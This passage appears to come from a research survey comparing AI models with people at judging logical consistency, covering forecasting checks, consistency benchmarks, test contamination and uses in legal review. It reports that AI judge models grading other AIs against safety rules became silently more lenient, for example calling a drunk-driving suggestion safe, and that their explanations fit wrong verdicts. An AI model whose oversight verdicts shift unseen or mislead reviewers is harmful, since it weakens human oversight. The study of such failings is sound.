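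The scale also stops at 180, and some people reach it. An expert who had scored 180 reviewed some of the explanations that Ku used to train a small model. A perfect score therefore ties a model with the top human scorers, and the test has no harder questions that could separate them.

*Watson & Holmes* (2026) reports a similar result from a detective game. At the start of 2025, models ranked in the bottom quarter when compared with computer science undergraduates at a leading university, and nine months later they ranked in the top 14%. They did worse when the evidence was spread over longer texts, even though those texts were far shorter than the models could in principle handle.

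### Where models are ahead, and where nobody has checked

The table sorts the main comparisons by who took part, including some from earlier sections.

| Task | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wason card task | ordinary participants | models of about 2023 ahead |
| Questions about everyday events | online participants | best models ahead, 90% to 71% |
| Short puzzles, with rereading allowed | ordinary participants | GPT-5 ahead, GPT-4 slightly behind |
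| Plot holes in short stories | English students | level in early 2025 |
| Eight logic and pattern puzzles | university professors | professors ahead of the average model in 2025 |
| Detective cases | computer science students | best models in the top 14% by late 2025 |
| LSAT | law school applicants | best models at or near the maximum |

The evidence that models beat typical participants is fairly good, at least on short written problems. Models also beat most educated people on the LSAT and in the detective game, but neither mainly tests consistency. Only one task here does so and has published scores for both models and trained readers. The best model only matched the readers on that task, and it is now long out of date. None of these studies compared models with logicians on sets of statements.

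Human scores are missing for the longer stories, the impossible mechanics problems, Huntsman and Thomas's graphs and the Oxford fallacies. Some of these scores would be cheap to collect. Sclar and colleagues paid their students $944.60 for 150 verdicts. At the same rate per word, three verdicts on each of the 200 longer stories would cost about $14,000.

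## Whether models that judge consistency well are consistent themselves

The comparisons so far usually gave the judge a finished set of statements. But a model also makes its own statements, in millions of separate conversations, and these can conflict. Someone who catches a model contradicting itself may reasonably wonder whether to trust its judgments about whether people are consistent.

### How a good judge can contradict itself

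Suppose a user asks a model how likely it is that a new bridge will open this year, and it answers 50%. In a separate conversation, another user asks how likely it is that the bridge will open and the old ferry will close, and the model answers 55%. These forecasts conflict because the second outcome requires the bridge to open, so it can't be more likely than the first. As with the forecasts about Argentina, the model would probably detect the conflict if it were given both numbers together, but each conversation contained only one question.

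Random variation alone can make a model's answers inconsistent, even if it judges consistency perfectly. If its answers average 60% for the bridge alone and 55% for the bridge and the ferry, they are consistent on average. But if each answer varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 5 points, the second will exceed the first about one time in four.

Models also make such mistakes within a single piece of work. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write formal proofs and used a solver to check each step. In one proof, GPT-5.2 concluded that A15 was true because "A16 or A15" was true. When the researchers showed it that step alone, it rejected the step and gave a counterexample in which only A16 is true. They repeated this with 928 invalid steps, one from each faulty proof by nine leading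 models. Every model recognised all of its own errors and, on average, rated them easy to spot.

Judging whether a step is valid is another way of judging consistency. A model that answered "invalid" every time would also have scored 100%, but it could not have supplied the counterexamples. The perfect score is less surprising because the test used only steps that the model had already got wrong once. If those errors were occasional slips, a second attempt would nearly always succeed. Arkoudas and Batzoglou add that a competent mathematician would not make such elementary mistakes, but they didn't test any mathematicians.

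### Finding errors without an answer key

Fluri and colleagues built a test that checks whether a model's answers conflict. The researcher chooses a rule that the correct answers to a set of related questions must obey, asks the model each question separately, and measures how far its answers break the rule. The test reveals errors without an answer key, so it is useful for questions about future events and for questions the model may answer better than its examiners can.

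The researchers also tested Leela on chess positions with only one legal move. Playing a forced move can't change who should win, yet in 0.4% of 400,000 positions it shifted Leela's evaluation by more than 0.1 on the scale from −1 to 1. On the rotated boards described earlier, a program that searched for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. A low failure rate on random questions is therefore weak evidence about how many failures a determined opponent could find.

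In the forecasting test, GPT-4 seriously broke the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100% in 11% of cases, and Bayes' rule in 59%. Bayes' rule says that the probability of A given B, times the probability of B, equals the probability of B given A, times the probability of A. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the thresholds for a serious violation were very different. For the first rule, the total had to miss 100% by more than 20 points. For Bayes' rule, the two products only had to differ by more than 0.04, which happens if three of the four forecasts are 50% and the other is 60%.

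Fluri and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. This cut serious violations of the first rule from 10.9% to 2.9%, as one would expect if the violations come from seeing one question at a time. But GPT-4's answers to different wordings of the same question became slightly less consistent.

### Putting a price on inconsistency

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten rules and measured every violation as the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecaster.

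If a forecaster gives 60% to each of two parties when exactly one of them must win, and will trade at those prices, a bettor can sell it a $1 ticket on each party for 60 cents. The bettor collects $1.20, pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents whoever wins. In the version that Paleka and colleagues use, prices move as the bettor trades, which makes the profit smaller. If *p* is the forecast for an event and *q* the forecast for its opposite, the guaranteed profit in dollars is:

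V = −2 ln [√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)]

This amount is zero when the forecasts add up to 100%, and about 4 cents when both are 60%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give 1 cent, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but give nearly 6 cents. The larger amount makes sense because the 89% forecast implies 11% for the other, eleven times the 1% given.

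The table shows how often o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed six of the ten checks on questions from prediction markets. The last column, derived from the rules, shows whether answering 50% to every question would pass each check.

| Rule | o1-mini failed | Would "always 50%" pass? |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | yes |
| Two wordings of a question get the same forecast | 56% | yes |
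| If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 27% | yes |
| "A and B" is no likelier than A or than B, and no less likely than their sum minus 100% | 24% | yes |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 60% | no |
| "A and B" equals A times "B if A" | 41% | no |

o1-mini broke the fourth rule, which covers the bridge and the ferry, about a quarter of the time. It failed more often on rules that require two quantities to be equal, partly because any error breaks an equality, while a "no more likely than" rule can still hold despite a small error. Failure rates for different rules are therefore hard to compare.

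Someone who always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks without knowing anything about the future. Paleka and colleagues point this out for three of the checks, and it follows from the definitions of the other four.

Among the forecasters Paleka and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate. The correlation between overall inconsistency and forecasting error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. But there were few forecasters, and a better model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. In another experiment, they made GPT-4o-mini more consistent by adjusting its forecasts to fit its answers to related questions. This did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules.

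### What the tests of 2026 measure

Cooper and colleagues, who also built the LMCA test of arguments, published a consistency test called ACCoRD in August 2026. It collects probabilities or preferences on conceptual issues from separate copies of a model. Models generated nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, such as the one about "A and B", and the researchers checked and approved the 567 that count towards the score. A perfectly consistent model would score 100, and the best model scored well below that. On a companion test of decision theory, whose questions have right answers, Claude Fable 5 got 98%. Conceptual questions probably make consistency harder, since a model with no firm view is more likely to vary its answers.

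*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* (2026) introduced ConsistencyBench, which has 1,904 questions in 493 linked sets. A model fails, for example, if it accepts "if A, then B" but denies "if not B, then not A". The best of 18 models, GPT-4.1, was consistent on 46.7% of the sets, although it got 83.0% of the individual questions right. The paper treats the difference as a gap in consistency, but GPT-4.1's ordinary error rate may explain most of it. The sets average 3.9 questions, so if a set counts only when every answer in it is right, a model with 83% accuracy and independent errors would pass about 49% of them.

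*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) has the same problem. Models read a case file and decided whether each of several linked claims followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. A solver then checked whether the answers could all be true together with the facts in the file. The answers passed in 56% of cases, and in 94% when the solver flagged conflicts and the model revised its answers. But because the check includes the facts, a single wrong answer can make a case fail even if it fits all the model's other answers.

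Two other studies do more to separate inconsistency from error. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* measures how often a model accepts the premises in separate conversations and then denies what follows from them. The seven models tested did this 17% to 58% of the time. Repeated sampling and reminders of the premises roughly halved the rate for the best models. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, wrote multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, so a model can fail only by not sticking to its choice. Size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics helped.

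### One rule at a time, or all 57

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found conflicts between a model's verdicts, similar to the conflicts between answers described above. It studied judge models, which are language models that grade other models' output. Six judges read 500 exchanges between a user and an AI and decided whether the AI had broken any of 57 rules, which the researchers had simplified from OpenAI's published rules for its models. The judges saw the rules one at a time and also all together.

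In one exchange, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when shown only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when shown all 57 rules.

When a judge saw the whole list rather than each rule separately, its verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, almost always becoming more lenient. The verdict on the list conflicted with the separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57. When judges gave a verdict on every rule within a single response, their overall verdict almost always matched those verdicts, so they could combine verdicts correctly even though the verdicts themselves had changed.

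We don't know which verdicts were right, because there was no answer key. Many of the largest shifts involved rules of style, such as "Be creative", and a judge given only that rule may find violations too readily. Other shifts are harder to excuse. In an example on Liao and colleagues' website, an AI urged someone who was "a bit buzzed" to take over from a drunker driver. The judge GPT-OSS-120B said this encouraged illegal behaviour when it was given only the rule against doing so, but called it "safe behavior" when it was given all 57 rules.

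Part of the growth in conflicts also comes from the number of checks, since each one is another chance for error. Suppose a judge is always right about the whole list but wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time when it sees a rule alone. It has a 44% chance of making at least one false report in 57 separate checks of an exchange that breaks no rules. This doesn't explain why the judges became more lenient on individual rules, but it makes the 40% to 80% less alarming.

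A change of verdict can be correct. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that courts often read one provision of a law in light of the others, but they object that the judge models do this silently, so whoever wrote the rules can't see which ones no longer have effect. When the researchers had a model rewrite the rules with explicit priorities and exceptions, about a fifth of the exchanges went from inconsistent to consistent, and 4% went the other way. Training one judge to match its own separate verdicts cut its rate of conflict from 71% to 38%. Making judges go through the rules one by one helped three of the six and made two worse.

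### Whether self-contradiction counts against a judge

Cooper and colleagues regard inconsistent answers to a group of questions as a good sign that a model's reasoning about those questions can't be trusted by default. Such inconsistency could also be a reason to doubt the model's verdicts on whether other people's answers are consistent. One reply is that judging and answering are separate tasks, so a model could judge consistency very well and still answer inconsistently. Huntsman and Thomas claimed superhuman performance only at judging.

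The evidence mostly supports that reply. The nine models that wrote invalid steps could all recognise them afterwards, so their writing mistakes don't show that they judge poorly. An inconsistent forecaster has certainly made a wrong forecast, but that doesn't show how well it would spot a conflict between two forecasts on the same page.

A model's own consistency matters when a verdict depends on several of its answers. A model that checks a long contract in sections has to interpret each section consistently with the others. If it takes "delivery" to mean dispatch in one section and arrival in another, it may report a conflict that isn't there or miss a real one. Coherence graphs have the same weakness if the model rates each pair of statements in a separate conversation. The verdicts may also vary between runs. In five runs, o3-mini's ratings of the same pair of statements ranged from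 0 to 5.

Liao and colleagues' method would work well for testing judges of consistency. If a model says that two clauses contradict each other and then says that a contract containing both is consistent, one of its verdicts is wrong, unless another part of the contract, such as a definition, changes what the clauses mean. If the clauses keep the same meaning, researchers could run this check on thousands of documents without knowing the right answer for any of them.

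Measuring both skills on the same material would also help. A researcher could ask a model 200 pairs of linked questions in separate conversations, then show it each pair of its own answers and ask whether both can be right. If it caught nearly every conflict, its inconsistency would be weak evidence that it judges poorly, and users could fix much of the problem by showing it its earlier answers. If it missed many, the doubts about its judgement would be justified.

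### Consistent and wrong

A model that fails a consistency check must have made an error, but a model can also pass with wrong answers. For example, the answers "whales are fish," "all fish have gills," and "whales have gills" are consistent, but the first and third are false.

A model judge's explanation can fit its verdict even when the verdict is wrong. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve models compared pairs of AI answers in seven languages and gave reasons for their preferences. Human readers saw only the reasons, for a sample in three of the languages, and tried to infer which answer the judge had preferred. When a judge had disagreed with the human verdict, readers inferred the judge's verdict from 87% of its explanations and the human verdict from only 2%. Someone who checked only whether the reasons fitted the verdict would therefore have approved most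 of these explanations, even though they supported the wrong conclusion.

"Wrong" here means only that the judge disagreed with a person. One person labelled each pair and a reviewer checked it, so some of the mistakes may be human. But the same thing can happen in logic. GPT-3.5 wrongly judged that evolution and a flat earth contradict each other, and its explanation fitted that verdict.

Agreement between models doesn't prove that their verdict is right. In 8.9% of Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons, the five best model judges agreed on a verdict that the human annotator rejected.

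### What a human baseline would look like

The results for forecasters, ACCoRD and the judge models seem to have no human scores for comparison, so they can't show whether models contradict themselves more than people do. People do contradict themselves. In an experiment from the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda, and most people rated her as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is the same mistake as the one about the bridge and the ferry, and many people made it even when they saw both options together.

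Mikhailov and colleagues report a human figure for one kind of consistency. They used a program to infer each verdict from the reasons given for it. The program recovered the verdict from 86.9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations and 82.7% of people's, which makes the model look slightly more consistent. But human readers recovered the verdict from 99% of 75 explanations written by people, so the program probably misread most of the human explanations that seemed inconsistent.

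Salla and colleagues may already have the data for a better baseline. Three people with experience in formal logic independently labelled the questions in each case file. Running each person's labels through the same solver would show how often one person's answers can all be true together, but the paper reports only how much the annotators agreed with one another. People also contradict themselves across separate passages, as the paper does when it describes a solver check of every label in one passage and a check of only 50 of the 390 cases in a later one.

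For forecasts, the main difficulty is memory. A model starts each conversation fresh, but a person who has just given the bridge a 50% chance will remember it when asked about the bridge and the ferry. Giving the two questions to different people doesn't solve this, because it measures disagreement between people. A fairer method would be to ask the same person the second question several weeks later, among many unrelated ones. It would also show both people and models the linked questions side by side. Sommer and Lombrozo found with whales and mammals that even the order of questions can change how often people's answers conflict.

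The study should repeat some questions word for word to measure how much answers drift. Fluri and colleagues did this with models and found that random variation explained less than a fifth of the serious conflicts between answers to different wordings of a question. People's answers could drift much more over several weeks, and a researcher who didn't measure this might mistake a change of mind for a failure of logic. The questions should also have outcomes that will soon be known, so that the researcher can score accuracy. If the study scored only consistency, a participant who answered 50% to everything could get one of the best scores.

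## How far a high score carries beyond the test

People who do well on one test of reasoning tend to do well on others, which is why law schools can use a few hours of questions to predict how well applicants will do in their degree. But the evidence for that link comes from people. A model may outscore people by using a method that works only on that test's questions, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that the model reasons better.

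### Clues in the wording

Some tests contain clues to the answers in the wording of their questions. A natural language inference test pairs a premise, such as "A man is playing a guitar on stage", with a hypothesis, such as "Nobody is making music". The task is to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple program to choose the label from the hypothesis alone. It was right for about 67% of the hypotheses in SNLI, the best-known test of this kind, while guessing would be right for about a third.

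The clues were habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses, and the program only had to learn them. When asked for a contradiction, many writers used words such as "nobody" and "no", or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity.

Language models can sometimes answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. In 2024, Nishant Balepur and colleagues showed four models the answer options without the question. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the models did better than always choosing the most common answer, by as much as 33 percentage points. They could sometimes work out the question from the options. That takes some intelligence, but it isn't the skill the tests were meant to measure.

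A researcher can check whether the wording of a consistency test contains clues to the answers by deleting one statement from each set and asking the judge to guess whether the full set was consistent. For example, a judge who sees only "If the valve is open, the pump is running" and "The pump is not running" can't use logic to tell whether the missing third statement conflicted with them. If half the full sets are consistent, the judge should get about 50% right, and a score of 65% would mean that the wording contains clues. The check works only if the deleted statement is needed for the conflict. Otherwise the remaining statements still contradict each other, and a good judge can beat 50% by logic alone.

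A judge may not have relied on a leak when it saw the whole set. Twin items, which are nearly identical but have opposite answers, test this more directly. For example, changing "The valve is open" to "The valve is closed" makes the inconsistent valve set consistent. A judge that answers "inconsistent" whenever it sees "not" will give both versions the same verdict. If a point requires getting both twins right, that judge scores zero, while guessing by coin toss scores 25% on average. Human judges should take both checks too, since they can also pick up a test writer's habits.

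### Items the model has seen before

A model's training data may include a test's questions and answers, so some of its score may come from memory. The simplest safeguard is to use unpublished questions. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the results of one such test, TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A leading expert could typically solve one in a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and run code, got 98% of the answers right for less than $3 per problem.

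That is strong evidence that a very high score need not come from memorised answers. So if a model's developer may have trained it on old logic puzzles, it is more reasonable to write new puzzles and test the model on those than to dismiss its success at judging consistency.

*LogiConBench* uses a program that can write thousands of new sets of statements in minutes. A model can't recall answers to new sets, but a developer could still train it on millions of others from the same program. A high score might then reflect practice on one type of problem. A second team could test whether the skill carries over by writing its own sets, with different sentence patterns and some ordinary prose.

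A model may also score lower on new items because they are harder. Suppose a model gets 95% on published sets and 86% on new ones, while people who have seen neither get 84% and 81%. The new sets are probably about three points harder, so memory of the published items might explain the other six points of the model's drop. Without the human scores, a reader might attribute all nine points to memory.

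Keeping a test private, as *TasteVal* does with all of its tasks, protects it for longer, but outsiders can't check the answer key. Readers could spot the two wrong answers in Kunze and colleagues' key only because the paper printed the items. A compromise is to publish a random sample, as Kelly and colleagues did with about a fifth of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, and to let independent logicians inspect the rest.

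Even on unseen items, a model's score can depend on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on a restricted-access set when the software carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure near the top. That may be the fairer figure to compare with people, who keep their train of thought between moves, but someone who runs the model with different software can't count on matching it.

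### Right once and right every time

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of judging a set of statements correctly on each independent try. Over four tries, it will be right at least once 99.99% of the time, which matters if someone can recognise a correct answer and discard the others. It will be right all four times only 66% of the time, which matters if someone has to rely on every answer.

Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure the second kind of performance. Its 544 prompts come in families of four, each with a simple question and three close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on single tries but averaged 85.8% when every try in a family had to succeed. Their individual scores on this stricter measure ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, and the lowest among twelve representative models was 18.6%. When one success was enough, the five best models passed every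 family, so they could solve these problems but didn't always do so.

The models' errors must have clustered in particular families. Each family required sixteen answers, four for each of four prompts. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes mistakes at random would answer all sixteen correctly in only 61% of families. The actual average of 85.8% implies that about one family in seven contained all the mistakes, with three or four wrong answers in each. This is useful to know because a user can learn to avoid a type of question that a model often gets wrong but can't do much about random mistakes.

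Nobody has given people the same test. The earlier estimate that people would answer every question correctly in about 21% of families assumed that their mistakes are random. If anyone who missed one question also missed all its variants, the figure would be 90.8%, the share of individual questions they got right. If people's mistakes clustered as much as the models' did, it would be about 57%. The best models are probably steadier than people on these questions.

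People can't take the test in quite the same form, because someone who sees a question four times will remember the first answer. A fair version would give each person all four variants once, mixed among other questions and spread over several days. Models would also answer each variant once.

Evidence from consistency problems suggests that people would find it hard to get every problem in a family right. In Legrenzi and colleagues' chair experiment, people got 97% of problems right when the obvious situation made all the statements true and 39% when it didn't. If a family contained one problem of each kind, people could get both right at most 39% of the time. A model that was right about both kinds 90% of the time would be far more reliable, provided its mistakes didn't fall on sets that every person finds easy.

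The 85.8% is also weak evidence about consistency judgements. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' tests, and judging a set of written statements requires none. Researchers could build families for a consistency test by changing the names, reversing the order of the statements and replacing "if" with an equivalent "or", since none of these changes would alter the right verdict.

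### From contradictions to whole arguments

An argument can be consistent and still be bad if its premises are false or its conclusion doesn't matter. Judging an argument's quality may require knowing what has been tried before and having a sense of which problems are worth solving.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this broader kind of judgement by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, first alone, then revising their scores after discussing disagreements in pairs. The test consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer.

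Claude Fable 5, the best of the models, agreed with 60% of these preferences. The other models did about as well as chance. Baig and colleagues estimated that researchers agreed with 77%, using scores from people who had not discussed the proposals with the person whose preference was in the answer key.

The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and the margin should be wider because the 92 pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement instead of 77%. Unlike the models, the researchers had also talked to a colleague before giving their final scores. Before these discussions, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time.

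If the questions have right answers, a key that disagrees with other experts this often must contain some wrong ones. If the researcher behind the key and the researchers used for comparison are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score about 87%, and Fable 5's score of 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64%.

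Fable 5 lost much of its score on 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. It agreed with the key on 69% of the other 74 pairs, which implies it agreed on only about four of the 18. Judges were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models' explanations suggest that they often did. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models improved by 17 points on these pairs. So part of the gap reflects a failure to follow instructions rather than weak judgement of research, though even 69% is below the human estimate.

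Baig and colleagues analysed why the researchers disagreed with one another. They attributed 44% of the disagreements to different expectations about what would work, or different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. Better skill at spotting contradictions would not have been enough to resolve these disagreements, because two people can differ on those points without either contradicting themselves.

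GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 of Yang and Wang's impossible mechanics problems but performed near chance on TASTE. These are only two small tests, but they show that a model can do very well on one skill and poorly on the other. Claude Opus 5 also performed near chance on TASTE, although Baig and colleagues place both models at the frontier on general tests of AI agents.

Models can also do better than experts at one part of research and worse at another. In *TasteVal*, a model chooses experiments for a fixed problem, a separate program runs them, and the model uses the results to choose the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best expert attempts, reaching the same score with less than half as much computing, though the margin is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient). Unlike the judges in TASTE, the model could learn from its mistakes as it went.

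In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability, but neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from its own office.

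Researchers could test whether skill at judging consistency carries over by giving the same models and people two tests from the same field, one on consistency and one on whole arguments. If models that improve on one also improve on the other, the consistency test predicts how well models judge whole arguments. A strong link among people would not show that the same is true of models, because models may have learned the two skills separately.

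### What a narrow skill is good for

A model that judged consistency better than people would be very useful even if it did nothing else better. Spell-checkers can't write, but they find typing errors that good writers miss. Laws, contracts and company policies contain far more combinations of clauses than anyone can compare, but a person can often check a possible conflict in minutes once a model has pointed it out. Wikipedia editors found more inconsistencies per hour with the CLAIRE system's help, even though the editors were better than CLAIRE at confirming them.

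*Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* proposes this kind of use for legislation, policy and court rulings. A model builds a coherence graph from the main statements in a text, and an exact calculation then finds the best way to divide them. This arrangement is sensible because the calculation adds no errors and a person can inspect every rating it uses.

One of the paper's examples is the Melian Dialogue, in which Athens demands the surrender of the small island of Melos. The best division puts the Athenians' warning that hope is risky for the weak on the Melian side, along with the Melians' claim that the unpredictability of war gives them hope. The paper presents this as a discovery about the argument. It could equally be a mistake, since the Athenians meant the warning to undermine that hope, and only a reader who examines the links between the claims can decide.

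Rules for AI models may be the best place to start using consistency judges, because the rules are short and their authors can change them. Liao and colleagues found that judge models often gave conflicting verdicts when applying 57 such rules, and the rules themselves might cause some of those conflicts. A consistency judge could compare the rules before anyone trains a model on them. It could also look for cases where two rules require opposite things, which is more useful than asking whether the rules conflict in general.

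### How few errors such a judge would have to make

False alarms are the main problem in a long text, because nearly all pairs of clauses are consistent. The figures in the table apply if a model compares every pair.

| Text | Pairs | False alarms at 1 in 100 | False alarms at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 rules for a model | 1,596 | 16 | fewer than 1 |
| A contract with 200 clauses | 19,900 | 199 | 2 |
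| A legal code with 1,000 provisions | 499,500 | 4,995 | 50 |

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, a 1% false-alarm rate means about 80 minutes of checking for the rules, 17 hours for the contract and more than 400 hours for the legal code. A judge that is excellent for the rules could therefore be useless for the code. A model could avoid most of this work by first discarding pairs that have no subject in common. If 2% of the code's pairs remained, a 1% rate would produce only about 100 false alarms, but any conflict within a discarded pair would go unnoticed.

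Current tests are far too small to establish a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 70 valid problems in the mechanics test described earlier and so raised no false alarms, but its true rate could still be about 4%. It would take about 30,000 consistent pairs with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

False alarms can be reduced by running the model twice and keeping only the conflicts it reports both times. Ku's results on the law school test suggest that strong models repeat roughly half of their errors, so a 1% false-alarm rate might fall only to about 0.5%. It would fall to 0.01% if the errors were independent. Using a different model for the second run might repeat fewer of the errors.

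Missed conflicts are harder to measure because nobody looks at the pairs that the model passed. Checking a random sample is almost useless when conflicts are rare. If a lawyer read 300 of the legal code's unflagged pairs and found nothing wrong, up to 1% of the rest could still conflict, which is nearly 5,000 pairs. A better test is to plant 100 realistic conflicts in a copy of the text and count how many the model finds. Some of these should involve three or more clauses, since comparing pairs can't detect those.

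The acceptable number of misses depends on what the check replaces. A legislature with no systematic check would gain from a model that finds 70% of the conflicts in a draft bill. Before a model replaces a review by lawyers, it should find at least as many of the conflicts planted in a test as they do. Even then, the lawyers should keep reading the most important clauses.

The model's explanations can fit a verdict even when the verdict is wrong, so reviewers need some protection from them. They could read the two clauses and record their own view before seeing the explanation. A supervisor could also mix in alarms known to be false and count how many the reviewers approve. If they approve most of them, they are no longer checking the model's verdicts carefully.

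Two legal provisions may contradict each other without causing trouble in court, because a later statute often overrides an earlier one and a specific rule often overrides a general one. A lawyer would have to decide whether a conflict matters and which provision should change.

False alarms are much more serious when the statements come from a witness or an asylum applicant. Truthful people still misremember dates and describe the same event differently on different days. An interview with 50 statements has 1,225 pairs, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 12 false alarms, which could do great harm if an official treats every reported contradiction as a sign of lying. The person should at least see the statements that seem to conflict and have a chance to explain them before anyone draws a conclusion.
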